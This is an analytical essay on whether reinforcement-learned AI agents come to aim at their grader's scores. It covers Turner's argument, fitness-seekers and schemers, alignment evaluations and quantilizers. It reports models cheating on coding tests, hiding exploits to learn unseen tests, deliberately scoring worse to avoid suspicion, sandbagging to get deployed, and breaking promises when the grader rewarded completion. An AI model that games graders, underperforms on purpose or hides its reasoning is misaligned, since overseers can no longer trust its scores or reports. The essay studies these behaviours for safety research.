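Wanting diamonds works well for an agent that only ever has to find diamonds. But developers train language models on many kinds of tasks, such as passing software tests, solving equations and giving polite answers, and all of them are scored. Højmark and colleagues argue that paying attention to the grader is therefore a reliable way to earn reward under almost any reward function. They expect this behavior to become more common as developers do more reinforcement learning and models learn more about their own situation.

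Turner answers that selecting for something doesn't necessarily produce an agent that wants it. Evolution selected for passing on genes, but people don't generally try to have as many descendants as possible. He grants that training on a wide range of tasks might strengthen thoughts about reward more than the skills for any single task, but points out that the same training also rewards doing the tasks. Neither point shows how strong each effect will be in a particular network.

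A contributor to the discussion *When is reward ever the optimization target* objects that Turner's thesis fails even for policy-gradient methods because of meta-learning, in which training produces a network that has its own way of learning. Suppose each episode presents a network with two levers, only one of which pays out, and the paying lever changes between episodes. A network that always pulls the left lever won't do well. A network with memory can try both levers and keep pulling the one that paid, so training will favour a network that does this. Such a network observes rewards and acts to get more of them, which makes it a clear exception to the idea that reward works only from outside, though it might be using the payout as evidence about which lever is correct without valuing payouts in themselves.

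Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026) describes three families of motivation that could produce behaviour that training strongly favours. A fitness-seeker wants to do well in training, or wants something closely connected with that, such as reward. A schemer wants something else in the long term and does well in training to have influence later. A kludge is a collection of narrower motives that together happen to produce the favoured behaviour. For example, an agent that likes diamonds, dislikes waste and avoids complaints from its supervisors might behave as well in training as one that only wants reward.

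Fitness-seekers, schemers and kludges can all earn the same rewards, so reward alone doesn't determine which one training produces. Redwood Research suggests that simplicity may favour fitness-seekers and schemers over kludges, since every task reinforces a single goal that applies everywhere. A schemer also has to keep in mind why it is seeking reward. If training never requires that extra reasoning, the schemer may lose it and become a fitness-seeker.

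It isn't clear that wanting a high score makes a network much simpler. An agent with that desire still needs to know how to write a working program or solve an equation. If the network has to learn nearly all of that anyway, having one general goal may make it only slightly simpler than having a collection of narrower motives. Redwood Research itself says it is far from certain that fitness-seekers will arise.

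Fitness-seekers can also want different things. One may want high reward for the current episode, meaning all the actions that share a reward. Another may care only about the return on its current action, which is the sum of the rewards that follow, usually with later ones counting for less. These two agents behave identically when developers give a single reward at the end of an episode, as is common with language models. A third may want to be deployed, and would give up reward if that made deployment more likely.

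None of these is quite the actor that Turner and Baker describe. An agent that wants reward for the episode would exploit a bug that let it overwrite the reward used in training, even if its program failed every test. The actor in the inner task would do this only if G gave the plan a high grade. Training could therefore produce a fitness-seeker and still not give designers the actor they wanted.

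Redwood Research proposes "honest tests" to find agents that want reward. Developers would truthfully offer an AI full control over its own weights and training in an isolated container, and see whether it sets its reward to the maximum. An agent that wanted reward now would accept, even if it expected developers to remove this tendency afterwards. An agent that wanted deployment would refuse to avoid discovery. But the AI might not believe the offer, in which case a refusal would be weak evidence of what it wants.

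### Cheating on METR's tests

An agent can cheat because it wants a high score, or because it has learned a shortcut without any interest in scores. Højmark and colleagues give the example of a model that has learned to add an instruction that skips difficult software tests. This is reward hacking, which means earning reward through a flaw in the task. They define reward-seeking as when a model represents its grader and lets its beliefs about the grader guide what it does. Turner similarly distinguishes finding unintended solutions to a task from trying to increase a reward for its own sake, and says his 2022 claim concerned only the latter.

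METR, an organization that tests AI models, found a great deal of cheating when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 (METR, 2026). According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, METR gave the model more than 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a whole day. It then estimated the length of task, measured by how long people take, that the model completes half the time. METR counts it as cheating when a model does better by exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a strategy the task forbids.

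The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR treated these attempts.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated task length | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | More than 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range of the tests |

METR detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same software, and it considered none of the three estimates robust.

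In one task, the model extracted hidden source code containing details of the expected answer. It might have done this to get a high score, but it might equally have wanted the right answer and ignored the rule about how to find it. In another case, it hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to learn about tests it wasn't meant to see. This is better evidence that the model was interested in the grader, since knowing the hidden tests mainly helps with passing them. But a model that had often earned reward this way could repeat the method without wanting the score.

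METR also believes that prompts and the exact wording of a task can affect how often a model cheats. This effect is consistent with a model that has learned habits for particular kinds of task, but wording could also change which behavior a score-seeking model predicts will score well. The tests can't distinguish these explanations because METR designed them to measure ability, not motive.

Apollo Research's *Scheming research* lists a separate July 2026 assessment that compared GPT-5.6 Sol with other models for strategic deception and sabotage. Apollo found no evidence that GPT-5.6 Sol posed a substantially higher risk of catastrophic scheming. A model can evidently cheat more than its predecessors without showing more signs of a long-term plan. METR reported in August 2026 that OpenAI agents in another evaluation had seemed mainly interested in how its scorer worked. This makes an interest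 in grades more plausible, but their interest in the scorer could also have been a means to some other end.

Højmark and colleagues cite an incident from Anthropic's documentation of its Claude Mythos model that is harder to explain as a habit or a simple desire for points. The model gained unauthorized access to the correct answers but deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". An agent trying to maximize its score on the automatic test would have submitted the perfect solution. This model behaved more as if it wanted to satisfy whoever might look at the score later, or at least to avoid getting caught.

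### What reward hacking does to other behaviour

Højmark and colleagues argue that training on overt reward hacking makes models misbehave more on prompts unlike those in their training. Their evidence includes *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, a November 2025 study in which Anthropic examined whether training on hackable tasks changes a model's behaviour elsewhere. It shouldn't if the model learns only a few shortcuts. Højmark and colleagues explain the spread by saying that models come to treat the grader's approval as a target separate from doing the task.

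The spread is evidence against a narrow shortcut, but it doesn't establish that the models want approval. A model that repeatedly breaks the rules in training might instead learn to act like a rule-breaking system in general. Inoculation prompting offers some support for this. In this method, developers tell the model during training that the hack is acceptable, which brings the rewarded behaviour closer to what the instructions ask for. Højmark and colleagues report that it partly reduces the wider misbehaviour. If the model had only learned to value high scores, it isn't obvious why permission would make a difference.

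OpenAI later ran some of Anthropic's evaluations on a version of o3 trained with reinforcement learning for capabilities but without safety training, and found no misaligned behaviour or reasoning. Successful reward hacking was very rare in that model's training, so the result doesn't contradict Anthropic's. The result is informative mainly because the same model's reasoning was so often about graders.

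### Models that think about how someone will assess them

Apollo Research and OpenAI reported in September 2025 that o3 sometimes wrote in its reasoning that a situation looked like a test of alignment. These remarks affected how often it misbehaved. In March 2026, OpenAI's researchers published their findings on the origin of this habit. During o3's capabilities training, the share of alignment tests in which the model said it might be in one rose from 2% to 20.6%, although the training included no alignment tests.

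They also measured a broader habit they call metagaming, in which a model reasons about rewards, scoring or oversight that isn't part of the situation described to it. Metagaming increased on tests of both ability and alignment. It increased even where the reasoning didn't get longer, so longer reasoning alone doesn't explain the increase. The model also searched its surroundings for a grader more often. In one test, while deciding how to answer a survey, it wrote that "we only care about grade for this conversation".

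These findings fit Redwood Research's account of how an interest in scores could develop. They also show that the model had a concept of a grader and used it, which is one condition of the inner task. It is less clear what the model was aiming at. A student who wonders what will be on the exam may care only about the grade, may need the grade to become a doctor, or may want to understand an unclear question.

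One of the tests is evidence against a simple desire for scores. The model learned that a high score on a set of questions would stop developers from deploying it. The final version of o3, which had also received alignment training, deliberately underperformed or otherwise misbehaved in 10.8% of these trials, up from 1.7% before the later stages of its training. A model that cared only about its score would have answered as many questions correctly as it could. OpenAI's researchers think the effects on deployment or on the model's abilities were at least part of its motive. This behaviour was still fairly rare, but it is closer to that of an agent that wants influence in deployment.

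A commenter on the forum version of *Metagaming matters for training evaluation and oversight* says the model often seems to persuade itself that a misaligned action is what the developers really wanted. An agent that cared only about the grade would not need this excuse. The model might want, to some extent, to do what developers intend, but also have a strong habit from training that leads it to misread their intentions.

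A model's written reasoning can also leave out its thoughts about the grader. In a test that tempted the model to falsify a log, metagaming fell from 54.9% to 2.7% between the end of capabilities training and the released version, while misaligned actions fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. OpenAI's researchers say they can't yet tell whether the model stopped thinking about the grader or just stopped writing such thoughts down.

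Anthropic has looked for such thoughts inside the network. Højmark and colleagues report that a monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity found signs of awareness of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes, including some where neither the prompt nor the model mentioned grading. Researchers also interfered with Claude Fable 5's internal representation of the grader. This changed the model's behaviour and lowered its reward in training, so the representation was helping the model earn reward.

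### Changing what a model believes about its grader

An agent that follows its grader should behave differently if it comes to believe that the grader rewards something else. Højmark and colleagues, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, built an experiment on this idea. They trained models on thousands of invented articles, memos and other documents, so that the models would absorb false information about the grader's preferences as if it were background knowledge. They didn't describe the preferences in a prompt because a model might recognize this as a test and choose the answer that makes it look good.

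One set of documents said, for example, that OpenAI's automatic grader prefers double quotation marks in computer code, while the company's leadership prefers single ones, a choice that doesn't affect whether the code works. The researchers trained a second copy of the model on documents that reversed the two preferences. They gave both copies ordinary programming tasks and compared how often each used double quotes. If the first copy uses them in 70% of its programs and the second in 20%, the model favours the grader's preference over the leadership's by 50 percentage points.

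The documents had to include someone whose preferences conflicted with the grader's, because in early trials with only one authority, models often inferred that other people wanted what that authority wanted. A model that learned the grader liked double quotes might then use them to please its users.

The researchers tested the method on three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model. They had trained one to please a grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method identified the right authority each time. But on three other sets of tasks, the version trained to please users slightly favoured the grader. The researchers attribute this to weak training of that version, and note that the original model already leaned toward the grader. Comparisons between versions of one model are therefore more trustworthy than a single result.

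They made such a comparison for four stages of o3's capabilities training, using 14 sets of coding tasks. The model became more likely to follow the grader between the early and late stages, whether the documents set the grader against users, leadership or an invented European law. Its preferences among the other authorities changed comparatively little. The increase was clear on two of the four main sets of tasks but uncertain on the other two.

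A further experiment tested honesty instead of quotation marks. The model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a certain editing tool, and then faced a task it could complete only by breaking the promise. One set of documents said the grader rewards completing the task while leadership demands honesty, and the other set said the reverse.

| Stage of training | Broke promise when grader rewards completion | Broke promise when grader rewards honesty | Gap |
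|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late model's honesty depended heavily on what it thought the grader would reward, and a similar difference appeared in a test about falsifying reports. These differences are much better evidence of an interest in grades than cheating is. A fixed habit of breaking promises would have produced similar rates under both sets of documents, and an agent that mainly wanted to follow the company's leaders would have shown the opposite difference.

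The method also gives some indication of what reward hacking does to a model. The researchers applied it to two models that others had trained to hack, and found that this training had made both more responsive to a grader's preferences about programming style, which had nothing to do with hacking. The average gap in favour of the grader rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5.

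The experiments don't show whether high grades are the models' final goal. The researchers' definition deliberately includes models that seek high grades as a means to something else, such as avoiding changes to their weights. This matters for the inner task because such a model would stop aiming at the grade once doing so no longer served its other goal.

The late version of o3 also is not an actor that cares about grades in every situation. Højmark and colleagues treat reward-seeking as a property of a model on a particular kind of input, since a model might try to satisfy users in ordinary conversation and think about graders only when a task resembles its training. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* likewise describes the misalignment of current models as somewhat incoherent, though increasingly similar to fitness-seeking. Reinforcement learning seems able to produce an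 unintended interest in grades. Turner's 2022 essay allowed for this, since he expected generally intelligent agents to care about reward to some extent, though not as their main motive. A grader-optimizer would have to care only about grades, in every situation, and none of these experiments produced such a model.

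## The argument that the pattern defeats itself

Turner's main argument assumes, for the sake of argument, an actor that cares only about grades, though no experiment has yet produced one. He argues that success at the inner task would make the outer task far harder, because developers would have built a capable search for plans that their grader overrates. In a comment on the first essay, he compares the inner task to loading a shotgun and the outer task to pointing it at one's own feet.

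Turner doesn't number his premises, but his argument needs four:

1. An actor that passes the inner task aims only at high grades.
2. A rich plan space contains plans that could earn a high grade without having any merit.
3. No grader that people can train gives all of these plans a low grade.
4. A capable actor finds a plan that the grader has wrongly graded highly.

The actor therefore proposes a plan with a very high grade, but the designers don't get the diamonds that the grade was supposed to measure.

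A high grade for a worthless plan isn't quite enough for this conclusion, since the plan also has to beat every honest one. A grade of 30,000 for the zirconia factory, for example, would have done no harm. Let B be the bad plans that the actor is able to find, and H the good ones. The argument needs

max G(p) over B > max G(p) over H.

A grader can be badly wrong about thousands of plans without meeting this condition, while a single mistake can be enough to meet it.

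The argument does not show that the result would be disastrous, because a plan that fools the grader might be gibberish that does nothing when the actor carries it out. Turner's separate reason for expecting disaster is that many of the top-graded plans would involve releasing a dangerous AI.

### An actor with no other aim

The premise that the actor aims only at grades is true by definition, since that is what passing the inner task means. Turner doesn't predict that developers will get such an actor, so his argument is aimed at people who want one. When Shah remarked that most AI systems trained with debate or iterated amplification would probably have direct goals, Turner agreed and added that he thinks "we thankfully won't get" grader-optimizers.

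Turner's argument still matters to people who don't set out to make an agent aim at a grader's scores. Shah would use a robust grader to oversee training and accept whatever motives the agent ends up with. He thinks it would be acceptable if the agent ended up aiming at the grader's scores, because the grader would be robust. If Turner's argument is sound, Shah couldn't rely on the grader's robustness in that case.

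Turner writes that the actor is "positively searching for adversarial inputs", which makes it sound hostile to the grader. Shah, in an exchange with Charles Foster, described it as indifferent. If the actor finds two plans with a grade of 40,000, one for making diamonds and one for making worthless stones, it has no preference between them. It will look for the grader's mistakes only if plans that exploit them get higher grades than plans that actually make diamonds, so most of the argument depends on the other three premises.

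Foster thought the actor's motives were bad in themselves, because the agent would want to manipulate its grader even if everything went according to plan. Shah answered that in that case the grader would be perfect, so the agent couldn't manipulate it. Foster later explained that the plan he had in mind included training the actor successfully but not finding a grader that nobody could exploit.

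### Plans that score well without merit

Turner gives three examples of how a plan might fool a sophisticated grader. In one, people with enhanced abilities spend 5,000 years working out how many diamonds a plan would produce over a century. He expects that some sequence of actions, among the enormous number possible, would impair their thinking so that they stop early and write down a huge number. In another, a program predicts the state of the world in 100 years and counts the diamonds. A plan could score well by producing diamonds that exist only briefly around the date of the count, or by benefiting from an error in the prediction. In the third, an AI grades plans by how strongly they activate its concept of a diamond, and some strange object might activate that concept more strongly than any diamond.

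These are plausible guesses, and Turner says only that such a plan "probably" exists for any simple grader. One commenter doubted that the richness of the plan space mattered much, arguing that if the grader is a procedure in the agent's head, the prospects for manipulating it seem unrelated to how open-ended the domain is. Turner replied that more can happen in an open-ended domain, and that the number of plans grows exponentially. For example, going from ten possible actions at each of fifty steps to twenty raises the number of plans from 10^50 to about 10^65. He also thought a position in the video game Dota 2 that emotionally manipulates a judge would be much harder to find than a real situation that does, since a real situation can play on the judge's own insecurities and memories.

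The comparison with Dota 2 is more convincing than the number of possible plans. Chess also has an astronomical number of possible games, yet none of them can make a program that checks for checkmate give a wrong answer. A large plan space is a problem mainly when the grader has to interpret the plans, because some plans can then exploit how it does so.

Designers can avoid the problem by listing the plans they will accept, as in the bubble-gum example, because the grader then has no general rule for a plan to exploit. Turner therefore limits his claim to agents that must find plans we couldn't have specified ourselves. He means this to include even agents with small tasks, such as picking five flowers or making ten diamonds.

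Being unable to specify the plan doesn't cause the trouble, though. Someone who wants the factors of 8,051 may not know them, but a grader that multiplies the proposed numbers will reject any wrong answer. This doesn't refute Turner, because a pair of numbers isn't a plan for acting in the world. But it suggests that the danger comes from having to predict what a plan will do, or having to judge it by evidence that the plan can manipulate. A person who grades a flower-picking AI from a photograph has this problem even though everyone knows what it means to pick five flowers.

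### Whether anyone can train a good enough grader

Turner thinks there is about a 95% chance that nobody will train a secure grader, or about 90% if the grader is reasonably smarter than the actor. He accepts that robust graders exist as mathematical functions but doubts that anyone will find one. In *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard*, he calls robust grading "extremely hard" and says that any approach that depends on it is doomed.

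When another commenter asked why designers couldn't find a clean description of the adversarial plans and forbid them all, Turner pointed to more than ten years of failed attempts by alignment researchers. The commenter replied that ridiculously few people had tried, compared with almost any easier field, and that most people don't expect a discovery until someone makes it. A decade of failures by a few researchers is a reason for pessimism, but it is weak evidence for a figure as high as 95%.

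Turner also imagined himself as the grader, a simulated person with limited time to say how happy a plan would make the world. The plan involves helping at a soup kitchen and working with children, and it seems good, but he doesn't know whether to give it 20 or 0.1 because he can't remember grading any other plan. Another copy of him might arbitrarily give a plan for political activism a number a hundred times as high. An actor could search for plans that happen to make the grader choose large numbers. Designers could reduce this problem by having the grader compare every plan with the same reference plan, but the grader could still be wrong about which is better.

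Shah's main reply is that the grader needn't be secure against every possible plan, as long as this particular actor can't exploit its errors. If the only way to fool a grader takes a thousand years of computation to discover, the grader is safe with an actor that has only a day to compute. Turner's percentages already concern graders paired with actors of a certain intelligence, so he and Shah partly disagree about how likely success is rather than about what counts as success. But Turner also objects to "evaluating every possible plan", which Shah's reply makes unnecessary.

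An actor that gets smarter may become able to trick its grader. Shah expects a good grader to reject plans that would make the AI much more intelligent without improving the grader to match. Foster observed that at least one plan that strengthens the grader has to score higher than every plan that tricks it, or the actor will prefer a trick. Shah agreed. The grader must therefore be robust enough for its actor before each improvement, including the first.

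Shah also thought Turner was imagining a grader that sees too little. Suppose the plan is to make a certain DNA sequence and release it in a pond. Someone who reads only the finished plan may not know what the DNA is for, though the actor does. Shah would let the grader see all the reasoning that led to the plan, and perhaps the actor's whole training history. The grader might then approve a plan without predicting its exact results, because it could see that the actor meant the plan to achieve the designers' goals in a normal way. This would make the grader's task much easier if developers could read the actor's reasoning reliably. The tests of o3 showed that they can't yet, because the model may think about its grader without writing the thoughts down.

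### An evaluator who prepares for 4,999 years

Wei Dai, another participant in the debate, proposed a more careful way to use the 5,000 years in Turner's example. Before looking at the plan, he would spend 4,999 years slowly improving himself and his AI helpers. If he still wasn't sure he could evaluate the plan safely, he would return an error without looking at it.

Turner answered that the actor will defeat this evaluator too, unless the procedure as a whole is a perfectly robust function from plans to grades. But the procedure has an advantage over the one in his example. The evaluator prepares the same way for every plan, so a plan can affect only the final year, not the preparation or the decision to look. If the evaluator decides not to look, every plan gets an error, and the system is useless but doesn't do anything dangerous.

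The remaining risk is that the evaluator wrongly concludes that it is safe to look. Turner's demand for perfect robustness seems too strong here because, as Shah argued, the evaluator has to withstand only the plans the actor can find. The more serious difficulty is that developers can't run a person for 5,000 years, so they would have to train a network to predict the evaluator's verdict, and an actor could look for errors in the network's predictions. Wei Dai's procedure makes it more believable that a robust grader exists in principle, but Turner's premise is about graders that people can train.

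### What the lower bounds of 2025 prove

A pair of papers accepted for AAAI 2026, an AI conference, may seem to prove that robust grading is impossible. They treat alignment as a problem of communication. N agents, which can be people or AI systems, exchange messages until they very probably agree, to within a small margin ε, about M objectives. The task has D distinguishable states. Even if every agent has unlimited computing power, the number of bits they must exchange in the worst case grows at least as fast as

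M · N² · log(1/ε).

For one objective, one person, one AI and a margin of 0.001, the bound is 1 × 4 × 10, or about 40 bits, ignoring a constant factor. That is no obstacle to a diamond grader. The bound becomes a serious obstacle when M is huge, as it might be for someone trying to specify all human values.

A different bound applies to agents with limited computing power that learn about the task by sampling it. If the agents have to agree about rare events, the number of computational steps can grow at least as fast as

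M · N · e^D.

Even with one objective, two agents and 100 states, this is about 5 × 10^43. The author concludes that in a large state space, no reward function is safe from exploitation everywhere.

This supports the claim that any real grader will have errors somewhere, at least in the worst case. It doesn't show that grading diamond plans is a worst case, that an actor would find the errors, or that plans that benefit from those errors would outrank the honest ones. The author advises testing the parts of the state space that matter most for safety instead of trying to cover every state, which is closer to Shah's position than to Turner's.

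A commenter argued that a language model already gets more information from its training text than it can store, since thirty trillion tokens (pieces of words) contain roughly 10^15 bits. If human values could be worked out from the text, developers would only have to point the model to them. The author answered that the bound applies no matter when the model gets the information. The commenter accepted this but noted that some bits are much easier to obtain than others. The effort required matters to a developer as much as the number of bits, and the bounds don't measure it.

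### Whether the actor has to understand the grader

Turner expects a real-world actor to be able to model its grader and therefore find the grader's weaknesses efficiently. The inner task already requires the actor to have some concept of the grader, so the first premise provides a little of the understanding that the fourth seems to require.

But an actor can exploit a weakness without understanding it. In a 2020 episode of AXRP, Adam Gleave discussed agents trained to defeat one particular opponent in settings such as simulated sumo wrestling. These agents were often easy to train, and some behaved in ways that looked silly but exploited a flaw in how the opponent had learned to play. Training reinforced whatever led to a win, so the agents didn't need to be told what the flaw was. In best-of-n sampling, the program that picks the highest grade may have no model of the grader at all.

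Understanding the grader also isn't always enough to find its errors. A programmer can know exactly how a website checks passwords and still be unable to work out anybody's password, because the check is easy to run but extremely hard to reverse. If a grader's errors were hidden in this way, even a brilliant actor might never find one. Learned graders' errors don't seem to be hidden like this. Kwa and colleagues' editing algorithm raised a reward model's score far above its normal range by making small changes to a text, without any understanding of the text.

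The claim that a capable actor finds a flaw therefore doesn't require a superintelligent actor that reads its grader's code, as Turner's explanation does. But none of this evidence shows how much search a given grader can withstand. Whether the actor finds a flaw depends on how rare the flaws are, how much the grader's responses help the actor find them and how much computation the actor can use.

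### Parts that work against each other

Turner considers the design unwise even if somebody manages to train a grader that the actor can never fool. He appeals to the non-adversarial principle, that designers shouldn't build a program that works to harm them. Even if such a program never finds a way to do harm, it still wastes computing power. He repeats a comparison to a toaster with a tiny refrigerator next to its heating element to cool the toast, which nobody would build. In an actor-grader system, designers create a search for high-scoring plans and then have to build a grader that isn't fooled by the plans that search finds.

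Shah asked whose purposes are supposed to conflict. AIXI has no standard apart from its reward by which it could judge the reward mistaken, and it wouldn't serve its own interests better if it stopped pursuing reward. Purposes conflict only if we count the designers as part of the system, because they wanted something other than reward. Turner confirmed that this was what he meant.

Shah then argued that the conflict is an ordinary principal-agent problem, which arises when someone relies on another party whose aims differ from their own. He thinks the problem is unavoidable and applies equally to an agent whose values are slightly wrong. He also pointed out that a system can have a purpose that most of its parts don't share. For example, a company tries to make money even though most of its employees aren't trying to make money for it.

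Foster argued that designers who succeed in building a grader-optimizer should expect one program to inspect another for ways to crash it or take it over. He contrasted this with an agent that wants diamonds and tries to avoid its own mistakes.

Wei Dai offered grantmaking as an example of how people cope with adversarial proposals. Funders in effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible, receive applications from people who may write them to exploit the funders' judgment. Funders recognize this danger, but they keep making grants and try to make their evaluations harder to fool. Turner agreed that they should, because they live in a world where some people want status and power. But he argued that someone who could design the whole system from scratch would be foolish to fill it with applicants who care only about the funders' ratings, especially if the applicants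 would eventually be smart enough to write out the funders' decision procedure as a program.

Turner's answer is persuasive as advice about which design to prefer when both are available. It doesn't show that the actor would fool the grader, and it has little force if developers don't know how to train an actor that shares their goal. Like funders, who can't choose who applies, developers may not have much choice about the kind of actor they get.

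### A strawberry and human values

Turner noticed that simple goals don't seem to make robust grading any easier. Nobody can write a grader for human values, which isn't surprising because they are complicated, but he sees the same difficulty with petting dogs, planting flowers, moving a single strawberry or playing tic-tac-toe. In each case, he expects a superintelligent actor that searches a large space of real-world plans to exploit the grader. He infers that the approach is hard to make work whatever the goal, and that the main difficulty therefore comes from the approach and not from the goals.

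The difficulty of grading comes more from the space of plans the actor may search than from the use of a grader. In tic-tac-toe, for example, each of the nine squares is empty or marked with a cross or a circle, so there are at most 3^9, or 19,683, arrangements. A program can check all of them and grade each correctly. Grading becomes difficult only when the actor can do anything in the real world to appear to have won, such as deceiving the person who reports the result.

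The lower bounds fit part of Turner's observation. The factor e^D is enormous even for one objective, so a large state space makes the problem hard however simple the goal is. But in that model the bound also grows in proportion to M, the number of objectives, so complicated values do add to the difficulty.

Turner presents the observation as a danger sign, but it rests on what he expects to happen in each case, since nobody has tested a superintelligent actor. In the weaker searches that researchers can test, the difficulty does depend on the task. In their main comparison, for example, Gui and colleagues found failures only in code generation. Even if the difficulty is the same across tasks, the reason may be that it is hard to evaluate the plans of an agent more capable than oneself, whatever the goal is and however the agent represents it. Shah favors this explanation, and if he is right,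 giving up graders wouldn't remove the difficulty.

### Whether developers can afford to stop searching for high scores

Even a sound argument against the pattern might not persuade developers to abandon it if searching for high-scoring plans is too useful. Wei Dai imagines two economically competing AI systems with equal abilities and resources, only one of which searches for the highest-scoring plan or approximates that search as well as it can. He expects the other to lose, so he would like to find a way to align AI without giving up that search.

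Turner thinks this is exactly backwards. An agent that considers every possible plan has to consider the ones that would fool it, so it must spend effort protecting its judgment against its own search. He thinks it would do better to close off large parts of the plan space and to decide what to think about next and for how long. Foster makes the related point that an agent running argmax considers the consequences of carrying out a plan, but never the consequences of using a certain method to come up with plans. If it did, it could foresee that an exhaustive search would return a plan that fools its grader, and it would choose another method.

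Wei Dai suggested that such an agent might still be running argmax over the plans it hadn't ruled out, one of which could be adversarial. Turner agreed there would be a risk, and said he was mainly criticizing argmax over the whole plan space. But he didn't want to call ordinary thinking a restricted argmax. He usually considers at most three plans, and most of his planning happens in the habits and quick judgments that bring those plans to mind.

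Turner is clearly right about literal exhaustive search. A computer that graded a trillion plans per second would need about 3 × 10^30 years to grade 10^50 of them. Any real competitor will search selectively. Searching more also brings diminishing returns, as it did in the earlier model with normally distributed errors.

This only partly answers Wei Dai, because an agent can search selectively and still aim at a score. Foster's reasoning applies to an agent that wants diamonds and would therefore regard a fooled grader as a loss, but a grader-optimizer would regard it as a success and keep using whatever method had found the plan. Turner himself told a commenter that once the grader exists, evaluation-child and value-child should need about the same computing power. The designers have to do the extra work of making the grader robust. A careless competitor could skip that work, and its AI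 might do very well until it found a plan that fooled the grader.

The commenter who had doubted that open-ended domains make manipulation easier raised a more practical version of the objection. People might build powerful AI systems that plan against a utility function, for example by generating several plans and picking the best, or systems might learn to do this by themselves. The commenter agreed that there are reasons to expect such systems to take power away from humanity, but knew of no algorithm that could safely replace planning. The only approach that seemed remotely close to working was to plan in much the same way, using a utility function that doesn't reward taking power. Telling developers not to build planners would help only if planning turned out to be ineffective, or if they could all be persuaded and their systems didn't learn to plan anyway.

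Turner replied that he doesn't think developers can or need to avoid planning. He objects to making the planner aim at a grader's output, because this forces designers to solve the extremely hard problem of robust grading. He hoped to show that agents with more realistic ways of thinking avoid that problem. He didn't claim to have a way to get the benefits of search without its risks, and he wrote that value-child would kill somebody who gave it bad values.

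## Ways to limit what the actor can exploit

Designers who keep an actor that aims at grades can try to make the grader's mistakes matter less by limiting how hard the actor searches, letting it submit only small decisions for grading, or building a better grader. Turner and Baker discuss several of these repairs in an appendix to their first essay and dismiss most of them in a few lines. But some repairs come with proofs, and researchers have since tested one in training.

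### Accepting any plan that is good enough

A satisficer carries out any plan whose grade reaches a threshold, instead of looking for the highest grade. With a threshold of 30,000 diamonds, both the factory of presses (graded 40,000) and the zirconia factory (graded 900,000) qualify. Argmax always picks the zirconia factory, while a satisficer picks whichever it finds first, so it doesn't favor a plan just because the grader overrates it the most.

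This helps only if honest plans are common among those that pass. Turner and Baker doubt that they are, for the same reason they expect most top-graded plans to involve releasing a dangerous AI. If a thousand plans fool the grader for every honest plan that passes, a random choice will be bad 99.9% of the time. They also consider capping grades at 1 so that some good plans get the top grade, but they expect many bad plans to get it too.

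Designers can make the actor less likely to exploit the grader by controlling which plans it considers first. For example, people who want diamonds think of mines and factories long before they think of anything that would fool a grader. A satisficer that starts with such plans may stop before it reaches one that fools the grader, but most of the safety then comes from the source of the plans.

A commenter on *When to use quantilization* compared this to paying teachers by their students' test scores. If pay keeps rising with the scores, every teacher has a reason to teach to the test. If teachers only have to reach a cutoff, those who care about real learning can reach it without teaching to the test, though bad teachers will still do so. The post's author replied that all the teachers might exploit the test as far as they can. The cutoff works for teachers who already care about learning,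 but a grader-optimizer is indifferent between passing honestly and passing dishonestly.

### Sampling from the top of a trusted distribution

Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a method that explicitly specifies where the plans come from. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) introduces the problem using the example of an agent that maximizes its stock market winnings regardless of whether it causes a crash.

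Taylor's alternative is the quantilizer. Designers choose a distribution D they trust, such as the plans people would propose for the task. The quantilizer ranks those plans by grade, keeps the top fraction q, and draws one at random in proportion to its probability under D. With q = 0.01, it draws from the best-graded 1% of what people would propose.

Let c(p) be the hidden harm of plan p, which is never negative and which the grader may have missed entirely. The plans in the top fraction have a total probability of q under D. To make their probabilities add up to 1, the quantilizer divides each of them by q, and it gives every other plan a probability of 0. So for every plan, the quantilizer's probability Q satisfies

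Q(p) ≤ D(p)/q.

Multiplying both sides by the harm and adding up over all plans gives

Σ Q(p) · c(p) ≤ (1/q) · Σ D(p) · c(p).

The left side is the quantilizer's expected harm, and the sum on the right is the expected harm of the trusted distribution, so the quantilizer's expected harm is at most 1/q times that of the people it learned from. If one in a million of their plans is disastrous and q = 0.01, the quantilizer's risk of choosing a disastrous plan is at most 100 in a million, or one in 10,000.

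A quantilizer that samples from the top 1% of a million equally likely plans chooses among 10,000 plans. If one of the million is disastrous and the grader wrongly ranks it first, the quantilizer still picks it only once in 10,000 draws on average. The proof assumes nothing about the grader's accuracy, which makes it unusually strong for this subject.

Taylor also proved that the quantilizer gets the highest expected grade of any rule that never multiplies a plan's probability by more than 1/q. The cap matters because any rule that makes some plan t times as likely can make expected harm t times as large, if all the harm lies in that plan. Best-of-n sampling also limits the risk, because the chance that at least one of n samples is disastrous is at most n times the chance for a single sample.

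The bound covers only one draw. An AI that draws 10,000 plans, each with a one-in-10,000 risk, has about a 63% chance of at least one disaster. Designers also have to apply the method to whole plans. If they quantilize each of three steps separately with q = 0.01, a whole plan can become a million times as likely (100 × 100 × 100), which is enough to turn a one-in-a-million disaster into a near certainty.

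Turner and Baker ask what the trusted distribution should be and how designers should choose q. They doubt that any q would yield mostly diamond-making plans if the distribution treats all possible plans as equally likely. That is a good reason to avoid such a distribution, but Taylor's method doesn't require one. Designers can instead use a distribution of human plans, which already includes plans for mines and factories.

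Choosing q is harder. Suppose the grades of human plans are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, a plan's value is its grade minus its hidden harm, and human plans have an average hidden harm of 0.01.

| q | Average grade | Largest expected harm | Guaranteed average value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (copying people) | 0 | 0.01 | −0.01 |
| 0.1 | 1.75 | 0.1 | 1.65 |
| 0.03 | 2.27 | 0.33 | 1.93 |
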